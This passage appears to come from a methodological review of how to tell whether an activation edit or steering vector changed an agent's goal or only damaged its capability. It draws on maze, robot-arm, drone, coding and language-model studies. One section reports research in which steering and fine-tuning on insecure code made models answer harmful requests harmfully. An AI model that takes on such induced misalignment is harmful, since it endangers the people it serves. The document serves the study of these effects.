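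The designers can therefore estimate *w* without knowing the true scale, but they can compare two agents' β only if they set the scale the same way for both. Making the door values add up to 1 is convenient because reaching both doors at once is then worth the same to every agent, whatever its *w*. But this scale is a convention, so an edit that halved the agent's interest in both doors would halve the estimated β, just as a loss of skill would.

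Even when β is known, the policy doesn't fully determine the reward. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that a Boltzmann-rational policy determines the reward only up to potential shaping and shifts of reward between the possible results of a move that leave the move's average reward unchanged. Neither change could turn a preference for the blue door into one for the red door, so this ambiguity is harmless here.

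A worse problem is that β describes only random mistakes that become rarer as more is at stake. An agent that can no longer get round walls makes the same mistake every time. If the troublesome walls mostly stand in front of blue doors, the fitted reward may wrongly favour red ones. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports similar failures with simulated biases. For some strongly optimistic or pessimistic agents, no reward function made the Boltzmann model fit well. For an agent that barely considered the future, the model fitted almost perfectly but failed to recover the true reward, because other rewards fitted just as well.

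The designers can measure this bias by also fitting the model to the weakened retrained agent. If the estimated *w* is 0.90 for that agent, an estimate of 0.88 for Edit A is no evidence of a different goal, but an estimate of 0.62 for Edit B would be.

### Choice curves and the rat's lever

Neuroscientists have faced a similar problem since the 1950s, when they found that rats will press a lever to receive electrical stimulation of certain brain regions. If a drug makes a rat press less often, it may have made the stimulation less rewarding or the rat less able to press. *At What Stage of Neural Processing Does Cocaine Act* (Hernandez, Breton and colleagues, 2010) explains that measuring the response at a single strength of stimulation can't distinguish these two explanations. The size of the drug's effect also depends on which strength the experimenter chooses.

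The *curve-shift method* measures how fast the rat presses across a range of stimulation strengths, which gives an S-shaped curve. In the usual interpretation, a drug that makes the stimulation less rewarding moves the curve sideways, because the rat needs stronger stimulation to press at the same rate. A drug that weakens the rat's muscles lowers the top of the curve, because the rat can't press as fast however strong the stimulation is.

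*The curve-shift paradigm in self-stimulation* (1986) tested this with eleven rats. The antipsychotics chlorpromazine and low-dose pimozide moved the curve sideways without much changing its shape. A muscle relaxant, a heavier lever and a limit on the pressing rate all lowered the curve's top, as expected, but also moved it sideways by small or moderate amounts. A loss of performance can therefore contribute to a sideways shift, and the experimenter has to judge whether the shift is too large for that loss to explain. *Dorsal raphe stimulation relays a reward signal to the ventral tegmental area* uses this reasoning to conclude that its treatment made stimulation less rewarding. The strength needed for half the maximum response rose by 50%, more than a 15% fall in the maximum rate could explain.

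For the two-door agent, the designers can plot how often it chooses the blue door against *x*, the number of steps by which the blue door is nearer than the red one. If each step costs the agent *c*, going to the blue door is worth *w* minus *c* times its distance, and likewise for the red door. The noisy-agent model then gives log-odds of choosing blue of

*k*(*x* + *b*), with *k* = β*c* and *b* = (2*w* − 1)/*c*.

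*b* is how many extra steps the agent will walk for the blue door before it is equally likely to choose the red one, and *k* is the steepness of the curve. Changing *w* moves the curve sideways, while changing β makes it steeper or flatter around the same midpoint. The designers can also add a *lapse rate*, the share of episodes in which the agent picks a door at random.

We start from an agent with a moderate preference for blue (*w* = 0.6, β = 20, *c* = 0.01, so *b* = 20) and make one change at a time. The table shows the percentage of levels in which the agent chooses the blue door.

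| | Blue 40 steps farther | Blue 20 steps farther | Equal distance | Blue 20 steps nearer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2 | 50 | 98 | 100 |
| Weaker preference (*w* = 0.5) | 0 | 2 | 50 | 98 |
| Less competence (β = 5) | 27 | 50 | 73 | 88 |
| Lapses in 30% of levels | 16 | 50 | 84 | 85 |
| Steps cost half as much (*c* = 0.005) | 50 | 88 | 98 | 100 |

The blue-door rate at equal distances falls in three of these cases, so testing only equal distances would not have shown the designers why it fell. Measuring the rate across the whole range of distances distinguishes the cases. An agent with a weaker preference still chooses the blue door almost every time when it is much nearer, whereas an agent with lapses never chooses it more than 85% of the time.

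An agent trained only to reach the blue door would have *w* close to 1. At the same step cost it would walk up to 100 extra steps, so in a small grid its curve would be flat at the top, and the designers couldn't measure the slope. The method is more useful for an edited agent with mixed goals. It works best on levels with a fork near the start, where the designers can record which branch the agent takes. Counting only episodes that ended at a door would mean selecting on an outcome the edit had changed.

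### What a sideways shift can hide

The last row of the table shows a problem that also arose in the rat experiments. The agent's preference for blue hasn't changed, but the curve has moved 20 steps because distance matters less to it. Pallikaras and Shizgal (2022), in *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry*, explain that a rat's effort depends on both the strength of a reward and its cost, so a change in either can move the curve sideways. *Dopamine neurons do not constitute an obligatory stage* calls the curve-shift method one of the field's gold standards but considers its results fundamentally ambiguous.

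Shizgal's group responded by varying the strength and cost of the stimulation together. The rat had to hold a lever down for a set time to earn each burst, and the experimenters recorded the proportion of its time it spent doing so. Plotting this proportion against strength and cost gives a surface called the *reward mountain*. A change in sensitivity to the stimulation moves the mountain along the strength axis, and a change in cost moves it along the cost axis. The two shifts can look identical when the proportion is plotted against only one of the variables.

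This changed how researchers interpreted the effects of several drugs. Hernandez and colleagues found that cocaine mainly made rats willing to press two to four times as much for a reward, rather than making the brain's reward circuits more sensitive, as researchers had long thought. A sideways shift under pimozide in 1986 had suggested that the drug weakened reward, but pimozide moved the mountain along the axis for required pressing in five of six rats and along the axis for reward strength in none. A shift along the pressing axis is still ambiguous, because it could mean that pressing feels harder, that other activities have become more attractive, or that every reward has lost value in the same proportion.

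The maze designers can't copy the method exactly, because a finished agent receives no reward during the test and they can't make the door worth more to it. But the formula for *b* shows which shifts are hardest to explain without a changed preference. A lower step cost flattens the curve as well as shifting it, so a shift with no change in slope is better evidence of a changed preference. No change in step cost or noise can make *b* negative when *w* is above one half. If the agent reliably walks past a nearby blue door to reach a distant red one, then within this model it prefers red.

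Colour blindness is harder to tell from a change of goal. An agent that wants the blue door but can't tell the colours apart will probably go to whichever door is nearer. Its curve will be steep and centred on zero, like that of an agent that values the doors equally. If Edit B's agent behaves this way, its 58% and 36% mainly reflect how often each door was nearer. The designers would still need a test of colour vision, such as the pits and puddles, to know whether the edit had changed the agent's goal or its ability to see colour.

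If the agent's policy involves chance, they should also run each level several times. An agent with a fixed compromise between the goals will usually choose the same door each time it plays a given level. If it goes to the blue door in about six out of ten runs at every level, it may be switching between two goals, and its average *w* would describe neither of them.

### One policy, many explanations

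All these methods rely on a model of how goals produce behaviour. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows why some such model is unavoidable. The paper is about computers that infer what people want from what they do, but the mathematics applies to any policy.

"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" divides an agent into a reward function *R*, which describes what the agent wants, and a *planner* *p*, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the agent's skills, biases and mistakes. A pair explains a policy π if *p*(*R*) = π. The paper's first theorem is that for every policy and every reward function, there is a planner that, paired with that reward function, explains the policy. To prove it, let *p* be the planner that ignores the reward and always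 outputs π.

More observation doesn't help, because the theorem already assumes that we know what the agent would do in every situation. Observation does help with ordinary ambiguities about reward. For example, if we know that an agent acts perfectly, watching it in enough environments can settle most questions about its goal.

Choosing the simplest explanation may not rule out absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces it, and they describe three absurd pairs that are about as simple as any can be.

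| Planner | Reward | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Always outputs π, whatever the reward | 0 for everything | The agent wants nothing |
| Takes the move with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the move that π makes, 0 for any other | The agent wants to do exactly what it does |
| Takes the move with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the move that π makes, 0 for any other | The agent hates everything it does |

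If a planner and reward together explain the policy, running the planner on the reward reproduces it. No such pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself, and each absurd pair consists of the policy plus a few lines of code. For example, the policy of taking the shortest path to the blue door has a short description, and the absurd pairs can use the same description, so they are only slightly longer.

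An agent that wants the blue door and plans well behaves exactly like one that wants to avoid it and plans as badly as possible. Reversing both the goal and the planning in a sensible explanation gives another of about the same complexity, so we can't use simplicity to decide which goal the agent has.

These results hold for any programming language in which a few basic operations, such as finding a maximum, are short to write. They need not hold in a language invented so that the sensible pair is a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but don't prove, that a sensible account of a *human* is considerably more complex than the absurd ones, because it would have to specify every bias in detail. This argument is weaker for a small maze agent.

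One of their appendices describes a case close to that of an edited agent. They imagine a person who behaves normally until a hidden switch is turned on, when someone overrides their behaviour so that it perfectly serves another reward. The complete behaviour fits a rational person whose wants change with the switch equally as well as a person who always wants the same thing but is forced to act against it while the switch is on. Most of us would choose the second description for a drugged or coerced human, but the designers of an agent with a steering vector hope that the first is true when the vector is on.

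### What the designers know besides the behaviour

The designers, however, know far more than the edited agent's policy. They have the original agent and the reward it trained on, they know exactly which numbers the edit changed, and they can compare the edited agent with a retrained one and with agents given sham edits. The theorem does not cover an observer with this additional information.

The reply is largely right, and it makes the absurd pairs easy to set aside. Nobody would describe the original agent as hating the red door and planning backwards, and if the designers described every agent that way, the comparison would come out the same, so they only need to keep to one convention. The theorem also doesn't stop them from testing what a change to the agent's skills would do. If Edit B's agent wants the blue door but confuses the colours, repairing its colour vision should send it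 to the blue door. If it still wants the red one, the repair should make no difference or even make it better at finding red.

But background knowledge helps only through assumptions that connect it to the edited agent. At least four are necessary:

1. The original and the retrained agent really pursue the red and the blue door, and not proxies for them.
2. The skills that the edited agent shows on neutral levels are also available to it when the doors are apart.
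3. The edited agent is trying to reach the doors on the neutral levels.
4. Its real goal is among those that the designers have thought to test.

Tests can count against each of these premises but never fully establish it. Armstrong and Mindermann call such premises *normative assumptions* and point out that people must share many of them, since we often agree about what others want and when they are being foolish.

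The assumption about skills seems the most likely to fail, because the neutral levels don't test colour vision. Edit B's errors therefore strongly suggest that something specific to the two doors has gone wrong, but they don't yet show whether the problem is in the agent's goal or its perception.

### Evidence from inside the network

Armstrong and Mindermann suggest looking at how the agent reaches its decisions. In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a very strong hand. Bob could beat it only with one unlikely pair of cards, but he is playing very confidently. Alice calls his bet. She may want to win money and have worked out the odds from the cards. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have concluded from his confidence that he will win. These opposite goals lead to the same action. If we could see that she calculates the odds from the cards and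 calls when her chance of winning is above one half, we would conclude that she wants the money.

That works only if the quantity we have identified as "the chance of winning" really is the chance of winning. Researchers need to test what the rest of the network does with the part they have named "the target", because the name alone doesn't show that it is the target.

Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) give a clear example of such a test in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* They trained 7-billion-parameter language models on a puzzle in which each move changes the state by a known rule, and the model writes down the state after every move. Part of the state is a hidden bit that depends on the order of the moves. Just after the model wrote this bit, they changed a small part of its activations, which they call a *register*, to the pattern for the opposite value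 and left the written text unchanged.

If the edit changed the state, the model should apply the next move to the new value. It did so in 80% of cases under one set of rules and 91% under another, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same kind. To test whether the edit had only pushed the model towards a particular answer, Shih and colleagues kept the edited state and swapped the next move for one that should lead to a different result. The model then gave the correct answer for the new move more often than the answer for the other move, by 57 percentage points under one set of rules and 68 under the other. In a further control, they copied in the activations from a real run that had continued differently, and the model followed the current move in 80% and 90% of cases instead of repeating what had happened in that run.

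Steering vectors did much worse when Shih and colleagues examined them in a similar way. They tested one vector that made a Qwen model put present-tense verbs into the past tense and one that made a Llama model translate English into Spanish. Each model saw ten examples with their answers shuffled, and the vector was meant to make it do the task anyway. For comparison, they recorded the same model's activations when the examples were correct. The table shows each intervention's effect as a fraction of the effect of copying in those natural activations at every remaining layer.

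| Intervention | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Steering vector at its usual strength | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Same vector, shrunk to the size of the natural change | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Natural activations copied in at one layer only | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Vector for a different task, at equal length | 0.665 | −0.028 |
| Random vector, at equal length | 0.175 | −0.316 |

The vectors that worked were 77 times as long as the typical natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. At natural size, they had almost no effect. They therefore didn't recreate the state the model is normally in at that layer when it does the task. In Qwen, a vector for a different task worked at least as well as the intended one, so success there is very weak evidence of what the vector represented.

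Shih and colleagues also gave the answers arbitrary labels and then swapped the labels. The unsteered models mostly followed the swap, but the steering effect didn't, which suggests that part of the effect was a push towards particular words. In the puzzle itself, a steering vector produced the intended next state in 64% of cases, not far short of the register edit, so the two edits would have seemed much alike from their output alone. But only 6 to 13% of the steering vector's squared length lay in the register's directions.

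Shih and colleagues tested each steered model on only one task and at one layer, chosen because steering worked well there. They changed activations only at the last word of the prompt, so the natural state could be spread over several words or layers. The results show that a steering vector can succeed without writing a new state, but they don't show how often successful vectors do write one.

For the two-door agent, the maze layout can serve the same purpose as the next move. The designers can keep Edit B's vector fixed and mirror each level so that the blue door is on the other side. They can also block the usual route halfway through an episode. If the edit installed the blue door as a target, the agent should turn the other way in the mirrored level and find another route around the obstruction. If the vector merely makes left turns more likely, the agent will keep turning left. In a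 small grid, the designers can calculate the right route for each goal, so they know in advance how the agent should move under each explanation.

A register for the target would also help detect a fault in colour vision. If the designers found one in the original agent and confirmed that changing it redirected the agent in many different mazes, they could read it in the episodes where Edit B's agent walks to the red door. If it contains "red", the old goal is still in place. If it contains "blue", the agent has the new target and probably fails to recognise the door. But such a register may not exist. In Shih and colleagues' puzzle, the edit worked only in models that had learned to write down every intermediate state. Models trained on the same moves with only the final answers stayed at chance. An ordinary game-playing agent has never had to write down its goal.

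## What have experiments on edited agents found?

Researchers have used edits to redirect agents that walk through mazes, control robot arms, fly drones and write code. Most of these researchers wanted to show that an edit could work, so they counted how often it did and ran only some of the checks that would explain the failures.

### Moving the goal inside a maze network

In an early experiment on the mouse-and-cheese network (2023), Mini and colleagues redirected the mouse by changing a single activation. To measure how well this worked, they removed the cheese from the maze, aimed the edit at each square in turn and calculated a *normalised path probability*. This is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the network gives to the moves on the direct route to the target square. If the route takes two moves, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, the score is √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6. A network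 that chose evenly among its five options (four directions and staying put) would score 0.2.

In 13 × 13 mazes, the single edit scored 0.647 on average. Changing one activation in each of the eleven cheese-tracking channels raised the score to 0.695. The relative improvement grows with the length of the route, because the probabilities for each move multiply. The mouse would walk a ten-move route without a wrong move 1.3% of the time at 0.647 per move, and 2.6% of the time at 0.695.

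Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit. The edited network was compared with the same network, unedited and given real cheese, because nobody had retrained a network to go to the chosen squares.

The edits may have damaged the mouse's navigation, but the weaker redirection has other possible explanations. Mini and colleagues think the network has other circuits for locating cheese, which they didn't find. There was no cheese in the maze, so those circuits would have detected none, giving the edited network conflicting information. The network also still tended to go to the top-right corner, and the edits worked less well the further the target was from the route to that corner, as we would expect if the corner still attracted the mouse. The path probability can't show which explanation is right, because it is low both for a mouse that stumbles towards the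 target and for one that walks perfectly to the corner.

The experimenters could easily have added a neutral test by leaving real cheese on a square and aiming the edit at the same square. If the mouse had then reached that square less reliably than with the cheese alone, the result would have shown that the edit was doing harm.

In one of their experiments, they replaced the activations in the eleven channels with those from another maze that had its cheese in the same place, which amounts to a sham edit. The network's most likely move at the fork between cheese and corner changed in 11% of 200 mazes, compared with 40% when the other maze had its cheese elsewhere. The channels therefore have some influence unrelated to the cheese's position. But a different move at a fork may reflect a different choice rather than lost ability, so even the 11% isn't a measure of damage.

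Mini and colleagues also subtracted a "cheese vector", the difference between the network's activations with and without cheese in the maze. The mouse then usually behaved as if the cheese were hidden. It may have lost interest in cheese or stopped seeing it. Distinguishing these explanations is the same problem as telling a changed goal from impaired colour vision in the two-door agent.

Mini and colleagues could have compared the edited network with a rough stand-in for a retrained one, but they didn't. Langosco and colleagues had trained fifteen networks, each with the cheese confined to a corner region of a different size, and the one with the largest region had much more practice at finding cheese away from the corner. Mini and colleagues used these networks to study which features of a maze predict the mouse's choice.

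### Edits that imitate a different instruction

A reference is much easier to get for agents that take their goal from a written instruction. In *Editing the Goal*, Perales Valdes and Garg (2026) worked with π0.5, a model that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs movements for a robot arm. They used a version further trained on LIBERO, a collection of simulated household tasks.

In one scene, the robot's instruction was to pick up the black bowl on the stove and put it on a plate, while an identical bowl stood on a wooden cabinet. Without changing the instruction, Perales Valdes and Garg changed how the model represented the word "stove". They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a long list and can turn features back into activations. They switched off the features most specific to "stove", switched on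 those most specific to "wooden cabinet", and recorded whether the arm went for the other bowl.

The model's behavior often does not depend on its instruction. In one group of tasks, the model succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts with no instruction. Perales Valdes and Garg therefore used only scenes where it succeeded in at most 3 of 10 attempts without one.

The table shows how many times out of 20 the arm completed the new task after an edit at the output of the first layer. For the random controls, it shows the range over three draws.

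| Old goal → new goal | 16 features per word | All eligible features, up to 64 | 16 random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowl on stove → bowl on cabinet | 20 | 8 | 0 |
| Bowl on cabinet → bowl on stove | 8 | 20 | 0 |
| Soup → dressing | 20 | 0 | 0–1 |
| Cream cheese → soup | 19 | 0 | 5–14 |
| Ketchup → barbecue sauce | 20 | 10 | 0–1 |
| Butter → tomato sauce | 16 | 19 | 3–4 |

When the unedited model received the new instruction in words, it completed the new task in 19 or 20 of 20 attempts. Perales Valdes and Garg call an edit *performance-preserving* if the edited model does about as well. An edit that meets this criterion must have installed the new goal and left the robot able to carry it out, at least in that scene. An edit that falls short may have failed to install the goal or damaged the robot's ability to carry it out.

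Twenty attempts are a loose criterion, though, because a robot with a true success rate of 83% could plausibly succeed in all of them. Tasks that the unedited model almost never fails may also be too easy to reveal moderate damage.

The misses look like those of Edit B. Across all the edits tested, 89% of the attempts that missed the new task completed the old one, so the arm usually still worked but fetched the wrong object. But this figure pools strong edits with many that had little effect. At layer 5, for instance, no swap redirected the robot in more than 4 of 20 attempts in the four grocery scenes, and a robot that an edit barely affects will carry on with its old task. The figure is therefore a poor measure of how much damage the effective edits did when they missed.

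With a second type of autoencoder, random features used as controls sent the robot to the new object in up to 17 of 20 attempts, compared with 10 and 9 for the real swaps in the same scene. Most of the high scores came from random edits that were much larger than the real difference between the words, by a median factor of 16 to 54. Success on those swaps is therefore poor evidence that the chosen features meant what they were supposed to mean. But fetching the tomato sauce after such a large disturbance is good evidence that the robot could still control its arm. The edits changed only the one or two tokens of the goal word, which probably protected the rest of the model.

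In the five scenes where the 16-feature swap worked well, removing the old word's features without adding the new ones redirected the robot in at most 1 of 20 attempts, so the swaps did more than weaken the old goal. A simpler edit, adding the average difference between the two words' activations at twice its natural size, redirected the robot in 8 to 10 of 10 attempts. Adding random vectors of the same length never did.

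An instructed reference has advantages over a retrained one because it has the same weights as the edited model. It has had no extra practice, and luck in a second training run can't affect the result. But it exists only for goals the model can already follow when told. It also changes what the comparison tests, because the model's underlying goal may be to do what the instruction says. In that case, the edit makes the model misread the instruction and leaves that goal alone. The two-door agent has no instruction to misread, and its designers want to change a preference that training built in.

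The depth of the edit also affected the result. Replacing the activations of the goal words redirected the robot up to layer 6 when the words described a location, but only up to layer 2 when they named an object. When Perales Valdes and Garg also replaced the activations for the rest of the instruction and the camera images, they could redirect the robot up to layer 13. By the middle layers, information about the goal has evidently spread beyond the goal words. An edit made there can miss this information and leave the robot pursuing its old goal, without damaging anything.

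The most direct test for damage was to remove single features while the robot did its original task. In 39 of 40 cases, the robot still succeeded at least 80% of the time. The exception was a feature related to "stove" that was also active on the camera images. Removing it everywhere cut success in one scene to below 20%, but removing it only at the word "stove" left success at 9 out of 10, so the feature evidently also had a use in vision.

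In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) redirected a coding model in a similar way. While the model was working through a list of small programming tasks, they changed the information that 250 of its attention heads (components that fetch information from earlier in the text) took from that list. The model then began the task from a different list about 94% of the time, even in another programming language. In a related experiment, they replaced the signals that determine what information these heads fetch. This produced the predicted task in about 57% of cases, compared with 3% for random heads.

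These rates show that the goal changed, but they are weak evidence about skill because the language model that judged the code gave credit for partial solutions. Blocking the 250 heads from reading the task list made the agent much worse at writing the next piece of code. The agent may still have known how to program, since losing access to the assignment would also make it write the wrong code.

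### Edits that reach the motor controls

Perales Valdes and Garg edited the part of π0.5 that reads images and instructions. Edits to a second part, the *action expert*, which produces the arm movements, have worked less well. Perales Valdes and Garg cite *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) as finding that steering individual features in the action expert mostly degraded the model instead of redirecting it.

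Rewriting the action expert's activations can sharply reduce task success even when no change is intended. Grant, Zhao and Wang passed the activations through a sparse autoencoder and back. When they averaged over the 50 tokens that represent upcoming movements, success fell from 89.9% to 3.3%, although the autoencoder reproduced more than 95% of the variation in its input. Averaging had removed the differences between approaching an object, handling it and finishing the task. Someone who steered the model through such an autoencoder without first testing it unsteered would blame the steering for the drop.

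They also recorded the action expert's activations during one task and copied them in, step by step, while the model faced a different scene with a different instruction. The arm followed the recorded task's path in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes. On a physical robot, they then shifted the block 10 to 15 cm from its recorded position. In all 50 attempts, the arm went to the old position and either picked up the wrong block or, if no block was there, closed on nothing. An agent with the goal of picking up the block would have reached for its new position. The edit had installed a sequence of movements, and anyone checking only which task the path resembled would have mistaken it for a goal.

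Copying activations into the part that reads the instruction worked better. On one set of tasks, π0.5 succeeded 90% of the time with the correct instruction and 6% with a blank one. When Grant, Zhao and Wang gave it a blank instruction but copied in activations from a run with the correct one, it succeeded 80% of the time. This restored (80 − 6) / (90 − 6) = 88% of the lost success, calculated like a normalised return. They conclude that the part that reads the instruction selects the goal and the action expert carries it out.

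Das, Chiu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Activation Editing*, found a similar division in a network that flies drones. Eight drones cross a room full of obstacles, each heading for its own target. A classifier watches the activations for signs of a coming collision. When it detects one, a second network replaces the activations with those it predicts would occur closer to the crash, which should make the drone react as if the danger were nearer. The edit therefore strengthens an aim the drones already had, and the experimenters could check capability by whether the drones reached their targets safely.

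At the edited layer, some activations represent the drone's own motion and the rest represent its neighbours and the obstacles. The table covers 2,600 simulated runs.

| Edit | Collisions | Runs without a collision | Drones that arrived safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5,623 | 0 | 58% |
| Neighbours and obstacles only | 583 | 2,175 | 64% |
| All activations at that layer | 67,951 | 128 | – |
| Autoencoder instead of prediction | 37,749 | 215 | 59% |

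An edit that left the activations about the drone's own motion unchanged cut collisions by 90%. Editing those activations too multiplied collisions by twelve, because the drones attempted manoeuvres they couldn't physically perform. The autoencoder edit, which compresses and restores the activations, shows that relying on one measure can be badly misleading. It caused nearly seven times as many collisions as no edit, yet the share of drones arriving safely rose by one percentage point.

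Part of the benefit could come simply from changing the drones' paths. Das and colleagues chose these 2,600 runs because the unedited drones crashed in every one, so almost any change might avoid some crashes. Every alternative method they tried except the autoencoder reduced collisions to some extent. The improvement persisted when they restored the simulator's random noise, but they didn't test a sham edit, which would have shown how many crashes an arbitrary change prevents. They also didn't retrain a policy for comparison.

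### Edits compared with a retrained policy

A year later, the same group made a much fuller comparison in *Steering Multirobot Behavior via Closed-Loop Affine Activation Editing* (Das, Chiu and colleagues, 2026). They wanted the drones to fly in square formations, so they used reinforcement learning to train a small network to adjust selected autoencoder features at every step, while the drone policy's own weights stayed fixed. They also fine-tuned the original policy on the same reward and trained another from scratch, both with the same amount of new experience as the steering network.

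Formation error is the average relative difference between the drones' distances from each other and the corresponding distances in the target square. The last two rows show edits that could only add to a feature and edits that could also multiply it.

| Policy | Formation error | Episodes without a collision | Drones that arrived safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.280 | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| Autoencoder inserted, no steering | 0.284 | 99.1% | 99.0% |
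| Fine-tuned | 0.199 | 93.5% | 89.0% |
| Trained from scratch | 4.715 | 0% | 0% |
| Edited, addition only | 0.096 | 76.4% | 81.4% |
| Edited, addition and multiplication | 0.086 | 98.5% | 99.4% |

The edited and fine-tuned policies in the last row also differ, but here the fine-tuned policy lost competence. Its formations were good early in fine-tuning and deteriorated as its navigation did. Tighter flying can't explain its extra collisions, because the edited drones kept closer to the square and crashed less. On a scale where the original policy is 0 and the fine-tuned one is 1, the edited policy scores (0.280 − 0.086) / (0.280 − 0.199) = 2.4, mostly because the fine-tuned policy is a weak reference. An earlier checkpoint might have been a better reference. The policy trained from scratch can't serve as a reference, because it never learned to fly stably in the time allowed.

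The capability columns are necessary because the two kinds of edit have almost the same formation error, but the addition-only edit caused a collision in nearly a quarter of episodes. Inserting the autoencoder without steering changed very little, so the autoencoder didn't cause the collisions. Inserting one into π0.5's action expert had been disastrous when combined with averaging, which suggests that researchers need to repeat this control for every network.

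However, a drop in safe arrivals can reflect a changed goal rather than lost capability. In another task, the drones had to avoid surveillance cameras that the original policy had never encountered. The full edit reduced sightings from about 3,597 to 1,151 per episode, and safe arrivals fell slightly, from 92.4% to 91.2%. Where cameras covered most of the room, some drones stopped short of their targets and stayed out of sight. These drones count as failures in the arrival rate even though they were following the new objective.

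In language models, researchers can build the edit directly from the retrained reference. Fine-tuning a model on insecure computer code is known to also make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six models this way and averaged the difference between each fine-tuned model's activations and the original's on the same prompts. They then added three times that difference to the original model's activations. The table shows, for four of the models, the percentage of 313 harmful requests that received a harmful and coherent answer.

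| Model | Original | Fine-tuned | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.0 | 19.8 | 23.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.6 | 21.7 | 57.5 |
| Gemma3-12B | 2.9 | 1.9 | 11.2 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 2.2 | 0.6 | 20.5 |

Cao and colleagues conclude that steering can be more dangerous than fine-tuning. But the steered model is often a poor imitation of the fine-tuned one. In Llama, it gave harmful answers about 30 times as often. The fine-tuned models' harmful answers also tended to contain unrequested programming, while the steered models' answers contained much less of it, so the vector seems to have carried over only part of what fine-tuning had changed. In a control using *secure* code, the fine-tuned model still answered 9.9% of the requests harmfully, while the vector built from that model produced no harmful answers and left all 313 answers coherent.

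The study compares the behaviour of steered and fine-tuned models, but does not test their knowledge, mathematics or coding skill. Its only measure of lost capability is coherence, which can miss such losses. Herbster and colleagues found that steering could lower a model's score on a knowledge exam by about 16 points while its coherence fell only a little.

Measuring coherence was still enough to avoid mistaking capability loss for a return to good behaviour. When Cao and colleagues varied the edit strength in Qwen3.5-27B, using a different set of layers, coherent harmful answers rose from 0.3% at strength 1 to 37.4% at strength 2.5, then fell to 12.8% at strength 3 and zero at strength 5. At strength 3, only 63 of the 313 answers were coherent, and 40 of those were harmful. At strength 5, the steered model had stopped giving harmful answers because it could hardly answer anything; only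 four of its answers were coherent.

A steering vector can sometimes match fine-tuning much more closely. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model by training only a small set of extra weights in one layer. In one task, the model learned the distances between a code-named city and other cities, and was then tested on whether it could name the hidden city. The extra weights pushed the activations along almost the same line at every token, so the fine-tuning was itself close to a steering vector. Steering vectors trained directly did as well as fine-tuning or better on these tests, except on a task with a hidden trigger, where both methods did badly.

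The researchers measured test accuracy but didn't check capability separately. For the city task, however, they added the vector only at the code name, so it couldn't have affected text that didn't mention the city.

An edit can also fail because the original model lacks a skill that the fine-tuned model acquired. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) gives an example with *backtracking*, in which a model stops and reconsiders an earlier step. A vector computed from the original model's activations reliably made the model fine-tuned for reasoning backtrack. Neither that vector nor one computed from the fine-tuned model made the original model backtrack. The original model already represented something related to backtracking but hadn't learned to act on it. If we compared the steered original with the fine-tuned model, we would find a gap in competence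 that the edit hadn't caused.

### Which checks did each study make?

No published study seems to combine a sound retrained reference with a separate measure of capability, a sham edit, a comparison at equal competence and an analysis of where the failures end up. The 2026 drone study comes closest. It had both kinds of retrained policy, but neither was a good reference, and it didn't analyse what the failing drones were doing instead. Like every other study in the table, it also didn't compare the policies at equal competence.

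| Study | Retrained reference | Capability measure | Sham or control edit | Equal competence | Where failures end up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini and colleagues, maze | No, real cheese instead | No | Same cheese position; random channels | No | Some examples |
| Perales Valdes and Garg, robot arm | No, new instruction instead | Old task, after removing single features | Random features and vectors | No | Yes, pooled over edits |
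| Grant, Zhao and Wang, robot arm | No | Task success | Autoencoder only; random direction | No | Yes, from the arm's path |
| Sen Sharma and colleagues, coding | No | No test of whether the code was correct | Random heads | No | No |
| Das and colleagues, drone collisions | No | Safe arrival | No | No | No |
| Das and colleagues, drone formations | Fine-tuned and from scratch | Collisions and safe arrival | Autoencoder only | No | No |
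| Cao and colleagues, harmful answers | Fine-tuned | Coherence only | Secure-code vector | No | Partly, from unrequested code |
| Wang, Engels and colleagues, hidden facts | Fine-tuned | No | No | No | No |
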